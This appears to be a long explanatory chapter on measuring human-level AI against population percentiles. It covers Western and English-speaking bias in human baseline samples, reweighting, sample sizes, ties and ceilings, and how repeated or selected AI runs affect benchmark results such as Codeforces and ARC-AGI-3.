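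## Bias toward English speakers and Western samples, and how to correct for it

If a definition names a population as large as all adults, nobody can test everyone in it, so a tester recruits a sample and uses it to estimate where an AI system would rank in the whole group. The estimate goes wrong when the people who take part score differently from those who don't. For example, if most of the people who take a general-knowledge test are university students, the system will rank lower than it would against the public.

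Whether a sample is biased depends on the population in the definition. Forty American radiologists could be a fair sample for a claim about American radiologists but a poor one for a claim about radiologists worldwide. Most samples lean toward people who speak English, live in rich Western countries and have many years of education.

### The WEIRD critique in psychology

The best-known account of the problem is a psychology paper, *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010), which used the acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the societies that most research participants come from. It cites a count of participants in leading journals from six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. About 96% came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States. In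 the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. A randomly chosen American undergraduate was over 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a randomly chosen person from outside the West.

The imbalance has shrunk only slightly since then. According to *Accelerating the science and practice of psychology beyond WEIRD biases*, a repeat of the count for 2014–2018 found that up to 93% of participants came from WEIRD societies, and 62% from the United States. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, a review of how psychologists describe their samples, notes that students also tend to be younger and more easily influenced than other adults in their own countries.

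A narrow sample is a problem if people in different societies perform differently. Henrich and colleagues argue that they do, and that WEIRD people are often at the extreme. One of their examples is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. In the 1960s, researchers measured the strength of the illusion in 16 societies. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, whereas the illusion had no detectable effect on San foragers in the Kalahari. An AI vision system that misjudged the lines by 10% would do better than the average American undergraduate and worse than the average San forager.

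Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, dispute this example. They argue that culture almost certainly does not create the Müller-Lyer illusion, because it also occurs in other animals, in senses other than vision, and in people born blind who later gain their sight. They also find the historical evidence inconsistent. In a 1905 study, two forest peoples in India, the Urális and the Sholagas, experienced a stronger illusion than English participants did. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* replies with data on several other illusions, and reports large differences between city dwellers in Britain and the United States, residents of a Namibian town, and rural Namibian villagers. The Müller-Lyer result is therefore shaky evidence by itself, but the case for wider samples doesn't depend on it.

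Some differences between populations concern preferences, not ability. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Players in industrialised societies, most of them undergraduates, typically offer 40–50% and often reject offers below about 30%. In some of the smallest societies studied, people made low offers and others accepted them. No offer is correct, so there is no score from which to calculate a percentile.

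Such differences affect benchmarks that compare an AI system's choices with people's. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models can stand in for the participants in 12 published studies. All the original samples were WEIRD, and 11 of the 12 were made up of university students. The paper warns against treating agreement with these participants as agreement with people in general.

### The people behind AI baselines

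AI researchers often recruit from an equally narrow range of people. Romero and colleagues cite *Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency*, a 2025 review by Wei, Paskov and others that documented small samples, convenience samples (whoever the researchers could easily reach), different question sets for people and models, and results without estimates of uncertainty.

*AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, has a baseline of 36 people: 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 IT engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. This sample doesn't represent adults who went straight from school to work instead of going to university.

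Online platforms reach more kinds of people, but researchers usually screen participants. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), which tests how well people and models work out the rules of small simulated worlds, recruited 517 English speakers through Prolific. It excluded anyone who was colour-blind or failed attention or comprehension checks. The remaining results still varied widely, which the paper attributes largely to differences in effort. It therefore defines "human" performance on each problem as the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, and describes this as the performance of the average engaged person.

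The screening makes sense for a test that relies on colours and concentration, but a comprehension check can also remove people who were trying hard and read English slowly. Because the human baseline is set at the 80th percentile, a system that falls short of it may still have done better than most of the people in the sample.

*GAIN* (2026) compares people and language models on decisions in which following a rule conflicts with reaching a goal. It recruited online workers who were at least 23 and had work experience, and it excluded students and full-time homemakers. Seven people judged each of 1,200 scenarios, but even these 8,400 decisions can't show how the excluded groups would have decided.

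Researchers often recruit people they know for specialised tasks, as METR does for its software tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), which compares models with the time people need for a task, recruited through its authors' professional networks. It collected 733 attempts and has 31 participation records, but it doesn't report how many different people these represent, because its two sets of records share no identifier.

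A sample drawn from many countries can still be uniform in education. *SciPredict* (2026) asked scientists to predict the results of experiments. A third of them came from the United States, 17.9% from Argentina, 15.4% from the United Kingdom, and others from countries including Mexico and Colombia. But 74.4% had doctorates, and everyone had at least a bachelor's degree. That is appropriate for a baseline of experts, but adding more countries would not make it a sample of the public.

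The people who write and label the questions also influence the result, because they decide what the test covers and which answers are correct. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examined the papers behind 30 benchmarks. Half of the benchmarks used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Most of the papers gave too little information about who these workers were, and only one reported any steps to address social representation. Kraft and colleagues also found skews by gender, religion and geography in the 20 datasets they analysed. If most questions about places concern Western countries, even a perfectly representative sample of the world's adults would be taking a test that favours some of them.

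### Which way the bias runs

A highly schooled sample usually makes a percentile threshold harder to reach on tasks that resemble schoolwork. This also applies to tests meant to measure basic mental abilities. *The cultural construction of “executive function”* (Kroupin, Davis et al., 2025) compared children's results on standard tests of executive function, the ability to control one's attention and behaviour in pursuit of a goal. Children in the United Kingdom did best, while children from the Kunene region of Namibia who did not attend school did worst and often never gave the kind of response the test required. Kroupin and colleagues conclude that the tests measure skills that develop in societies with universal schooling.

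Executive functions are one of the ten faculties in DeepMind's cognitive framework, so the problem could directly affect a test of AI. A system would need a much higher score to match the median British child than the median unschooled Namibian child. We can't infer from the study how large the gap would be among adults.

*Principles for Adapting Assessments of Executive Function across Cultural Contexts* suggests a reason for such gaps. School gives children practice at tasks with no everyday context, such as repeating a random string of digits. A child who does badly at this may have no trouble remembering a parent's instructions for a chore with several steps. An AI system that recalls more digits than most unschooled adults is therefore not necessarily better than they are at remembering what they need to remember.

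Niebaum (2026), in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, defends a more limited use of the tests. He agrees that cultural factors probably explain the differences in average scores. But he reanalysed the data, which also included reading and mathematics results for the Bolivian and Namibian children who attended school, and found that the tests still captured meaningful differences between children within these groups. If he is right, a test can rank people sensibly within one community but compare communities poorly, and a percentile for all the world's adults requires a test that does both well.

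On other tasks, a WEIRD sample makes the threshold easier to reach. Henrich and colleagues describe research in which Americans asked to identify a maple commonly say "tree", whereas people in the small-scale societies studied name the kind of tree. Suppose an AI system can identify 60 of 100 local plants from photographs, while every city dweller identifies fewer than 40 and every farmer more than 70. The system would score above everyone in a sample of city dwellers, but at the 50th percentile in a sample with equal numbers of city dwellers and farmers.

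In some tests, the answer key favours one population. In another experiment that Henrich and colleagues report, researchers showed people an arrow on a table, turned them around to face a second table, and asked which of two arrows there was like the first. Dutch speakers chose the arrow that pointed to the same side of their bodies, left or right. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, chose the one that pointed in the same compass direction. Both answers are reasonable, but if the tester counts only the Dutch answer as correct, the Tzeltal speakers fail, and an AI system that has learned the usual English way of describing directions gains a higher percentile. Recruiting more Tzeltal speakers would raise the system's percentile further, because it would outscore more people whose reasonable answers were marked wrong.

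The bias can go in either direction, so no fixed correction works for every test. A tester can't, for example, always add ten points to a system's percentile to allow for an educated Western sample.

### Language on both sides of the comparison

Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of fluent speakers, which is reasonable, but the resulting percentile applies only to English. A system that writes better English than 90% of fluent speakers may write poor Amharic, and a tester would have to compare it with fluent Amharic speakers to find out. A definition that requires the 90th percentile in "writing" should specify which languages count and whether the system has to reach the threshold in all of them.

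Many other tests are in English only because the researchers work in English. Someone who reasons well but reads English slowly will lose marks on an English logic test because of their reading. If the tester admits only fluent speakers, that person is excluded from the sample instead. *AwarenessBench* let its participants use electronic dictionaries and translation software for academic terms, which helps with unfamiliar vocabulary. Giving people the whole test in their best language would solve the problem more completely.

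The tester must then decide which language the AI system should use. Language models learn from far more text in English than in most other languages, so this choice can also change their scores. Suppose 100 Swahili speakers take a reasoning test in Swahili, and an AI system answers 80% of the questions correctly in English but only 68% in Swahili. If 70 of the speakers score below 80% and 45 score below 68%, the system is at the 70th percentile in English and the 45th in Swahili, so it meets a median requirement only when tested in English.

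The relevant result depends on the claim. A claim about how well the system can reason justifies testing the people and the AI each in their best language, but a claim about how well it could replace a local adviser in Tanzania does not, since its clients will write to it in Swahili. The *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard calls for developers to report any differences between the test that people took and the one that the AI took, and a difference in language is worth reporting too.

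High scores on popular benchmarks are weak evidence of performance in languages other than English. Kraft and colleagues examined 30 benchmarks and found that 29 were only in English. Only 12 of the benchmark papers stated which language they used. The exception, XQuAD, consists of questions from an English benchmark translated into ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese. Testers can use it to compare a model's scores on the same questions across languages. But the subjects are still those chosen for the English benchmark, so a question about something familiar mainly to English speakers will still be unfamiliar to many Hindi readers.

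### Reweighting a biased sample

When a sample contains every relevant group but in the wrong proportions, a tester can correct it with post-stratification. This means calculating a result for each group separately and then weighting the groups by their shares of the target population. For a percentile, the formula is

percentile = W₁P₁ + W₂P₂ + …,

where W is a group's share of the population and P is the percentage of that group that the AI system outscores.

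Education is a good example because it affects scores on so many tests. Burnell and colleagues propose requiring an upper-secondary education, which by a rough estimate would exclude half of the world's adults. The share excluded is far smaller in most rich countries, and it also depends on what age counts as adult and which vocational courses count as equivalent.

Suppose an AI system outscores 40% of people who finished upper secondary school ("graduates") and 80% of those who didn't. A tester recruits 100 adults, 80 of them graduates. The system beats 32 of the graduates and 16 of the others, so it is at the 48th percentile of the sample and just misses a requirement to reach the median.

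Now suppose that only 20% of the target population are graduates. The tester keeps the two group results and changes the weights:

0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 80 = 8 + 64 = 72.

The system is now at the 72nd percentile of the population and passes comfortably, although its performance hasn't changed. With these group results, it reaches the median whenever graduates make up no more than 75% of the population. It is at the 60th percentile of the world's adults if half of them are graduates, the 64th if 40% are, and the 56th if 60% are. In this case, a rough estimate of the share of graduates is enough to decide whether the system passes.

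This weighting makes the estimate less precise. Each of the 20 non-graduates in the sample counts as four people, and each graduate as a quarter of one, so the non-graduates carry 80% of the weight. A few unusual people among them could shift the result considerably.

Reweighting also assumes that the people in the sample are typical of their group. Non-graduates who sign up for online studies in English may well read more, and have more practice with tests, than other non-graduates. Suppose that only a quarter of the population's non-graduates resemble the ones in the sample, and that the system would outscore 95% of the other three quarters. It would then outscore about 91% of all non-graduates, and its true percentile would be the 81st, not the 72nd. Weighting by education can't remove this error because it puts both kinds of non-graduates in the same category.

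A tester can divide the sample further, for instance by age, language and region, but a small baseline soon has too few people to fill every group. Three levels of education, three age groups and ten languages make 90 combinations. The *AwarenessBench* sample has 36 people, so it could cover at most 36 of these combinations, even if the researchers had chosen people for variety.

### Groups that nobody tested

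Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the sample, because there are no results to weight. If the tester had recruited only graduates, we would know that the system outscores 40% of graduates, but it might outscore none of the non-graduates or all of them. The table shows how much uncertainty this leaves.

| Graduates' share of the population | Percentile when the sample includes both groups | Possible range when the sample has only graduates |
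|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48th | 32nd to 52nd |
| 50% | 60th | 20th to 70th |
| 20% | 72nd | 8th to 88th |

The range of possible percentiles is as wide, in percentage points, as the missing group's share of the population. If the missing group is 5% of the population, the tester can often ignore it, unless the result is close to the threshold. If it is 80%, the tester can conclude almost nothing from the sample.

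A tester who has good reason to think that a missing group would score lower than the sample can use this to narrow the range. In the bottom row, if the system outscores at least as many non-graduates as graduates, it is at the 40th percentile or higher. But this is an assumption about the task, and the examples of plant names and compass directions show how it can fail.

The reliable remedy is to recruit people from the missing group and give them a test they can read. When that costs too much, the tester can narrow the claim to match the sample, such as "the 48th percentile of English-speaking adults who take paid online studies in the United States". This sounds less impressive than "human level", but readers can tell who took part.

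### Estimating the world's results with language models

Romero and colleagues propose using language models to predict how the whole world population would do on a question, based on the results of the people who have answered it. They call this a form of post-stratification, but ordinary post-stratification uses results from testing members of each group. Here, the language model estimates the results of untested groups from whatever it learned about people in training.

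The method starts with text-only questions for which there are published human success rates. They come from five sources:

- PISA 2009, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science.
- TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for pupils of about 9–10 and 13–14.
- ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests. Its original sample had nearly 97,000 people, most of them students and about 75% of them in the United States.
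- A two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study of British adults who were 40–69 when they joined.
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions that 189 residents of the United States and the United Kingdom answered.

A language model then rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. The ratings run from 0 to 5 or more and follow a published set of descriptions called ADeLe.

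The researchers then use a language model to extrapolate from the test-takers to the world's population. They give the model the question, its correct answer, a description of the people who took the test, and the share of them who succeeded, and ask what share of the world's people would succeed under similar conditions. For example, one PISA question gives a formula that relates the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute, and asks for his walking speed. 19% of the pupils got it right. The model has to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person anywhere in the world in 2025 would do so, after allowing for differences such as age and schooling. The researchers used five models (GPT-5 Chat, GPT-4.1, Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 3) and 27 wordings of each request.

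The last step converts the estimated share into a level on the logarithmic scale described earlier. With base 10, a question that 19% of people can answer is at level 0.72. If a model estimates that only 8% of the world could answer it, the question moves up to level 1.10.

Levels measure the difficulty of questions, whereas percentiles rank people, but one can convert between them under a simplifying assumption. If everyone who can answer a hard question can also answer the easier ones, a system that can just manage questions at level L is at about the

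1 − B^(−L)

point of the population, where B is the base. With base 10, levels 1, 2 and 3 correspond to the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles. The scale therefore separates exceptional performers, whom percentiles crowd together just below 100. In exchange, it squeezes everyone below the 90th percentile into the space between 0 and 1, with the median at 0.3. It suits a question about surpassing experts better than a question about matching the typical adult.

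To find the base for each ability, Romero and colleagues compared the ADeLe ratings with the models' estimates of how many people would succeed. They got about 32 for volume (roughly, how long a task takes a competent person), 5.1 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension. This means one person in 33 million could answer a level 5 question for volume, but one in ten could answer a level 5 question for comprehension. Comparing AI systems on the uncorrected levels would therefore be seriously misleading. The corrected levels are still uncertain, because no test in the data is large enough to check a figure of one in 33 million.

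### Whether the extrapolation works

Nobody knows the true success rates for the whole world, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller problem. They gave the models the success rate of one subgroup of test-takers, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. The researchers already knew that rate, so they could measure the models' error.

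For comparison, the paper also reports unadjusted figures, which use the subgroup's own success rate as the prediction for everyone. In the table, an error of 5 points means predicting 45% or 55% when the true rate is 50%. The correlation shows how closely the predictions follow the true differences in difficulty between questions, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

| Test | Average error of the five models | Average error without adjustment | Correlation for the five models | Correlation without adjustment |
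|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

The adjustment reduced the average error on ICAR for all five models, and by more than half for the best, GPT-5 Chat. It also raised the correlation for three of the five.

The adjustment did not help overall on TIMSS. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5 Chat had slightly smaller average errors than the unadjusted figures, by 0.8 and 0.5 points, but the other three models had larger ones. All five had lower correlations, so the adjustment made it harder to tell which questions were difficult. The comparison is approximate because the adjusted and unadjusted figures do not cover exactly the same country samples, but it gives no reason to prefer the models' predictions for TIMSS to the raw results. Romero and colleagues attribute the weaker performance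 to the greater variety in the test's content and participating countries, and expect better models to narrow the gap.

An estimate for the whole world has to handle variety. The ICAR test was also an easier problem than the one the method is meant to solve, because each subgroup was part of the full sample that the model had to predict, and most of that sample were students. Extrapolating from young American test-takers to other ICAR test-takers is much easier than extrapolating to elderly farmers in Bangladesh.

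The five models' estimates for the world's population also differ. The paper compares these estimates with the measured success rates of the people who took each test. On TIMSS, DeepSeek V3.1's estimates differed from the measured rates by 8.8 points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45 points. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore differ from each of the others' by at least 34 points on average. Without measurements of the world's population, we can't tell which model's estimates are closer, but a system's level could depend heavily on which model a tester chose.

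Romero and colleagues warn that because language models have known Western and English-speaking biases, scales presented as universal may treat particular cultural or educational norms as the standard of difficulty. They sorted countries by how well the predictions worked and found two clusters. The correlation was about 0.59 in the cluster that included the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. It was about 0.02, no better than chance, in the cluster that included Egypt, Morocco, Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and Finland.

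The researchers interpret this as an effect of cultural distance and argue that the method fails in a predictable way. Finland and Singapore fit that explanation less well than Egypt. Both have rich, highly schooled populations, and the researchers suggest that the models misjudge the order in which schools there teach each topic. They also formed the clusters from the prediction results and looked afterwards for what the countries had in common, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on new data.

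A separate problem is that the target population, the whole world, includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this may make "human level" easier for AI to reach than a healthy, educated sample would. They reply that the population only sets the unit of measurement, as the size of the Earth once set the length of the metre. Researchers can then place any group on the scale, including educated adults, and compare an AI system with that group.

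This is a good answer if the scale is accurate. But a tester who needs to rank a system among Indonesian adults would be relying on the models in a country where their predictions of difficulty were close to useless. Testing a few hundred Indonesian adults in Indonesian would be slower, but the result would at least come from the population specified in the definition.

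## Choosing the 50th, 90th or 99th percentile, and measuring it

Even after a population is chosen and fairly sampled, a definition of human-level AI must specify how high in that population an AI system has to rank. Most definitions pick the 50th, 90th or 99th percentile. AI may take anywhere from a few months to several decades longer to reach the higher percentiles, and confirming that it has reached them requires testing far more people.

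### What each percentile is for

The 50th percentile, or median, is the level of a typical member of the group. It suits the claim that AI can do what people ordinarily do, but not the claim that people have nothing left to add, because half the group is still better than a system at the median.

The 90th percentile is the level of a strong performer. In an office of 20 engineers, two are above it, and they are probably the ones the others ask for help. A client who hired an engineer at random would have a one in ten chance of getting someone better than a system at this level.

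The 99th percentile is near the best, but in a country with 300,000 nurses, 3,000 are still above it. This threshold suits work whose results depend on a few exceptional people, such as finding a security flaw that everyone else has missed. Burnell and colleagues mention a stricter option, requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Like TasteVal's best-attempt baseline, the maximum also tends to rise with the number of people tested.

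### How far apart the percentiles are in ability

A percentile shows what share of people score lower, but not how much better one person is than another. For that, a tester needs to know how scores are spread out. Many test scores roughly follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, where the 50th percentile is the average, the 90th is 1.28 standard deviations above it, and the 99th is 2.33 above it. If a test has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, those percentiles are at scores of 100, 119 and 135. Only 9% of people fall between the 90th and 99th percentiles, compared with 40% between the 50th and 90th, but the score gap is about four-fifths as large.

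The size of a standard deviation in output depends on the task. *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) combined studies of individual workers' output. The standard deviation was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in the most complex. Sales jobs, which the paper treated separately, varied even more. The table converts these figures into percentiles, assuming a normal curve and setting the average worker's output at 100.

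| Complexity of the job | 50th percentile | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 124 | 144 |
| Medium | 100 | 141 | 174 |
| High | 100 | 162 | 212 |

An AI system that produces 50% more than the average worker is above the 99th percentile in a simple job but below the 90th in a highly complex one. These figures describe a wider range of people than jobholders, because Hunter and colleagues adjusted for the weaker applicants whom employers had rejected.

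Some kinds of output don't follow a normal curve. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) examined 198 samples with more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A power law fitted the great majority of these samples better than a normal curve did. Under a power law, most people produce little and a few produce a very large amount. For example, if the share of people who exceed a given output is inversely proportional to the square of that output, the 90th percentile is 2.2 times the median and the 99th is 7.1 times the median. Moving from the 90th to the 99th percentile then takes almost four times as much extra output as moving from the 50th to the 90th.

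Later papers moderated this conclusion. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argued that the shape of the distribution depends heavily on what researchers measure. Most people score near zero on counts of rare achievements, such as awards or articles in leading journals, even if their everyday performance follows a normal curve. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared more types of curve on 229 samples. In about three-quarters of them, the best fit had a long upper tail that thins out faster than a power law's. So extreme performers are more common than a normal curve implies, but usually less extreme than the 2012 paper suggested.

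In a definition of human-level AI, the measure matters as much as the percentile. An AI at the 90th percentile of mathematicians on an exam may need only a few more correct answers to reach the 99th, but if the measure is theorems published in a career, it could need several times as many theorems.

### How long AI takes to get from the median to the top

If an AI system's ability rises at a steady rate, the time it takes to get from one threshold to the next is the distance between them divided by that rate. Suppose people's ability at a task follows a normal curve. An AI system that improves by half a standard deviation per year takes about 2.6 years to get from the median to the 90th percentile and another 2.1 years to reach the 99th. At five standard deviations per year, the same steps take about 3 months and 2.5 months.

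The time AI has taken to cross the human range has varied widely between tasks, according to accounts AI Impacts published in 2020. Chess programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to better than any person, and Go programs took more than 30. In StarCraft, a strategy video game, programs took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level. Image recognition programs took only about three years to get from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs sort into categories.

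The spans for games start at beginner level, and those for chess and Go end above the level of the world champion, so they overstate the delay between the median and the 99th percentile. Chess programs played like average tournament players in the late 1960s and reached master level in the early 1980s, which suggests a delay of about 15 years. A 1965 forecast of "human-level chess" could still have been right for one reader and about 15 years off for another if they had different percentiles in mind.

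A more recent example comes from Codeforces, a website that runs live programming contests and rates everyone who enters. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) gave Codeforces percentiles for four of the company's systems, and OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) added higher ones.

| System | Published | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
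| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | September 2024 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming | September 2024 | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that failed the public tests | February 2025 | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with its full method for choosing what to submit | February 2025 | 2214 | 98th |
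| o3, early version | February 2025 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The population is the active participants on the site's global leaderboard. OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the top 200. If 200 people make up the top 0.2%, the population is about 100,000 people, a small and unusually keen fraction of the world's programmers.

OpenAI calculated these ratings from simulated contests. For o3, it used 12 contests from late 2023 and 2024, all held after the model's training data ended. The model could submit ten programs per problem and received credit if any of them passed the full tests. Human entrants see only the results of preliminary tests during a contest, though OpenAI says these usually agree with the full ones. Entrants also earn more points for faster solutions, so OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. These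 are reasonable approximations, but a rating from a live contest would be stronger evidence.

On these figures, OpenAI's models went from below the median to the 99.8th percentile in the five months between the two publications. But DeepMind's AlphaCode had already ranked near the middle of human entrants in early 2022, and its successor, AlphaCode 2, reached the 85th percentile at the end of 2023. Counting from AlphaCode, AI took about three years to get from the median to the 99.8th percentile, which is still far quicker than in chess.

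Codeforces ratings are also much further apart at the top of the range. A competitor with a 400-point lead has odds of about 10 to 1 of finishing higher in a contest. The 62nd and 89th percentiles are 415 points apart, while the 89th and 99.8th are 1,051 points apart, which corresponds to odds of more than 400 to 1. If the ratings followed a normal curve with the spread implied by the 11th and 62nd percentiles, the 99.8th percentile would be about 2010, but it is above 2700.

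AI has continued to improve since then. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reported in September 2025 that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached that level. In February 2026, the next version had a Codeforces rating of 3455, according to *A major update to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reasoning mode* (2026), a forum post relaying a Google announcement. This is 731 points above o3's rating, but o3 was already at the 99.8th percentile, so the percentile could rise by at most 0.2 points. Beyond about the 99th percentile, a rating or a rank is more informative than a percentile.

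### Why a fast crossing on one task may not generalise

Competitive programming suits the way AI companies train reasoning models. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems and learn from each result. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Much professional work, such as marriage counselling, doesn't provide that kind of feedback.

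Even within programming, the gains were uneven. On Codeforces, o1-preview scored at the 62nd percentile and o1 at the 89th. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also reports results on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 projects meant to resemble everyday software development. There, o1's first-attempt success rate was 63.92%, an increase of only 3.03% over o1-preview. Those projects have no human percentiles, so we can't tell how many developers o1 overtook, but a forecaster extrapolating from Codeforces would have expected a much larger gain.

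In March 2026, more than a year after o3 reached the 99.8th percentile on Codeforces, the best model scored 0.5% on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software. Progress on both tests was fast once it began, but it began at very different times. A definition that covers many tasks may therefore not be met until AI reaches the required percentile on the last of them, even if AI needs only a few months to cross the human range on each.

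When AI is improving quickly and people's abilities are close together, the choice of percentile has less effect on the date of the milestone. Moving the threshold from the median to the 90th percentile would have delayed the milestone by months on a task like Codeforces in 2024, but could delay it by a decade or more on a task where progress resembles that of early chess programs. Anyone who dates a milestone for human-level AI in general has to guess which pattern its slowest tasks will follow. The fast cases are a biased guide, because companies publicise the tests on which their models have just overtaken people.

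### How many people a tester needs

A sample gives only a rough estimate of a population's percentile. Suppose a tester recruits 100 people at random. Each has a 90% chance of scoring below the population's 90th percentile, so about 90 of them will, but the number could easily be 85 or 95. If the tester ranks the scores from lowest to highest, the population's 90th percentile lies between the 84th and the 96th score in about 95% of such samples.

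An AI system that outscores 88 of the 100 people could thus be above or below the 90th percentile. To show with 95% confidence that it has reached that threshold, it would have to outscore at least 96 of them. A system exactly at the threshold would outscore 96 or more only about 2% of the time, but 95 or more about 6% of the time.

A small sample may not include anyone above the threshold, so the first thing to check is how likely that is. The chance that none of n randomly chosen people is above the 99th percentile is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. For the 90th percentile, the chance is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 29.

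A tester can also use these numbers to decide how strong a conclusion to draw when the AI system outscores everybody in the sample. If the system were below the 99th percentile, more than 1% of people would outscore it, and a random sample of 299 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. Outscoring all 299 is therefore good evidence that the system is at the 99th percentile or higher. If one person in the sample outscores the system, the tester needs a larger sample to support the same claim.

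| Threshold | People needed if the system outscores all of them | People needed if one person does better | Chance that ten people include nobody above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 5 | 8 | 0.1% |
| 90th percentile | 29 | 46 | 35% |
| 99th percentile | 299 | 473 | 90% |

These sample sizes are minimums. A sample of 299 may include only one or two people above the 99th percentile, too few to tell what score marks the threshold. Even with 1,000 people and normally distributed scores, the tester's estimate of the 99th percentile has a typical error of 0.12 standard deviations, about three times the error for the median. A tester who has to reweight a biased sample will need even more people.

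This makes some definitions impractical. It might be possible to test 299 adults on mental arithmetic in a week, but testing 299 heart surgeons on a task that takes them a day would be extremely expensive, and some rare specialties may not have 299 people in the country. A definition for such a field can use the 90th percentile instead, or an existing record that covers the whole profession, such as surgeons' results over the previous five years.

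### Ceilings, ties and luck

An easy test can make a high percentile impossible to reach. Suppose eight of 100 people answer every question correctly. An AI system that also gets full marks outscores only the other 92, so it can't get above the 92nd percentile, however capable it is. If 60 of 100 people get nothing right on a very hard test, a system needs only one correct answer to reach the 60th percentile and pass a median requirement. Before choosing the 99th percentile, a tester should check that strong performers get different scores on the test.

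Ties make other percentiles ambiguous too, especially on short tests. Suppose 40 people score below 7 out of 10, 25 score exactly 7 and 35 score higher. If the tester counts only the people it outscored, an AI system that scores 7 is at the 40th percentile and fails a median requirement. It passes if the tester counts each tie as half a win, which puts it at the 52.5th percentile, or as a full win, which puts it at the 65th. Each convention has its uses, but a definition has to specify which one applies. The choice matters less on a longer test with more possible scores.

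Luck also tends to raise the upper thresholds, because some of the people near the top of a single test guessed well or happened to know the topics. Suppose luck makes the spread of scores 1.25 times as wide as the spread of ability. The 90th percentile of scores is then 1.6 standard deviations of ability above the average, so a system that always scored exactly in line with its ability would have to be more able than about 95% of people to reach it. Testing people several times and averaging their scores would lower the threshold but cost more. If luck helps and hurts people equally, the median barely moves, which is another reason it is the easiest percentile to measure.

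### Which of the AI system's runs counts

Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI system's results can also vary widely when it repeats the same task, particularly if the task has many steps. Suppose the human median on a test is 68, the 90th percentile is 80, and a system scores 61, 66, 70, 74 and 82 on five runs. Its average of 70.6 meets a median requirement but not a 90th-percentile one. Its best run meets both, and its two worst runs meet neither.

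Developers can also let a system make many attempts and select from them. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 11.1 out of 15 with one attempt per problem on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students. The average rose to 12.5 when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 13.9 when a scoring model chose among 1,000 attempts. OpenAI's claim that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the United States refers to the 13.9 average.

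The Codeforces results relied on a similar method. For each problem, o3 produced 1,162 programs, and a learned scoring function chose which ones to submit. On one problem from December 2023, only six of the programs were correct. Ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the scoring function found one on its first submission. This selection is a real ability of the whole system, and people also discard bad ideas before they submit. But someone who asked the same model for a single program to solve this problem would usually have received a wrong one.

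The settings a model runs with can affect its score even more than the number of attempts. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 38.3% when OpenAI used two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old material instead of losing it. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted such settings as long as they are available to every customer, were not developed for the benchmark, and are reported with the results and the cost.

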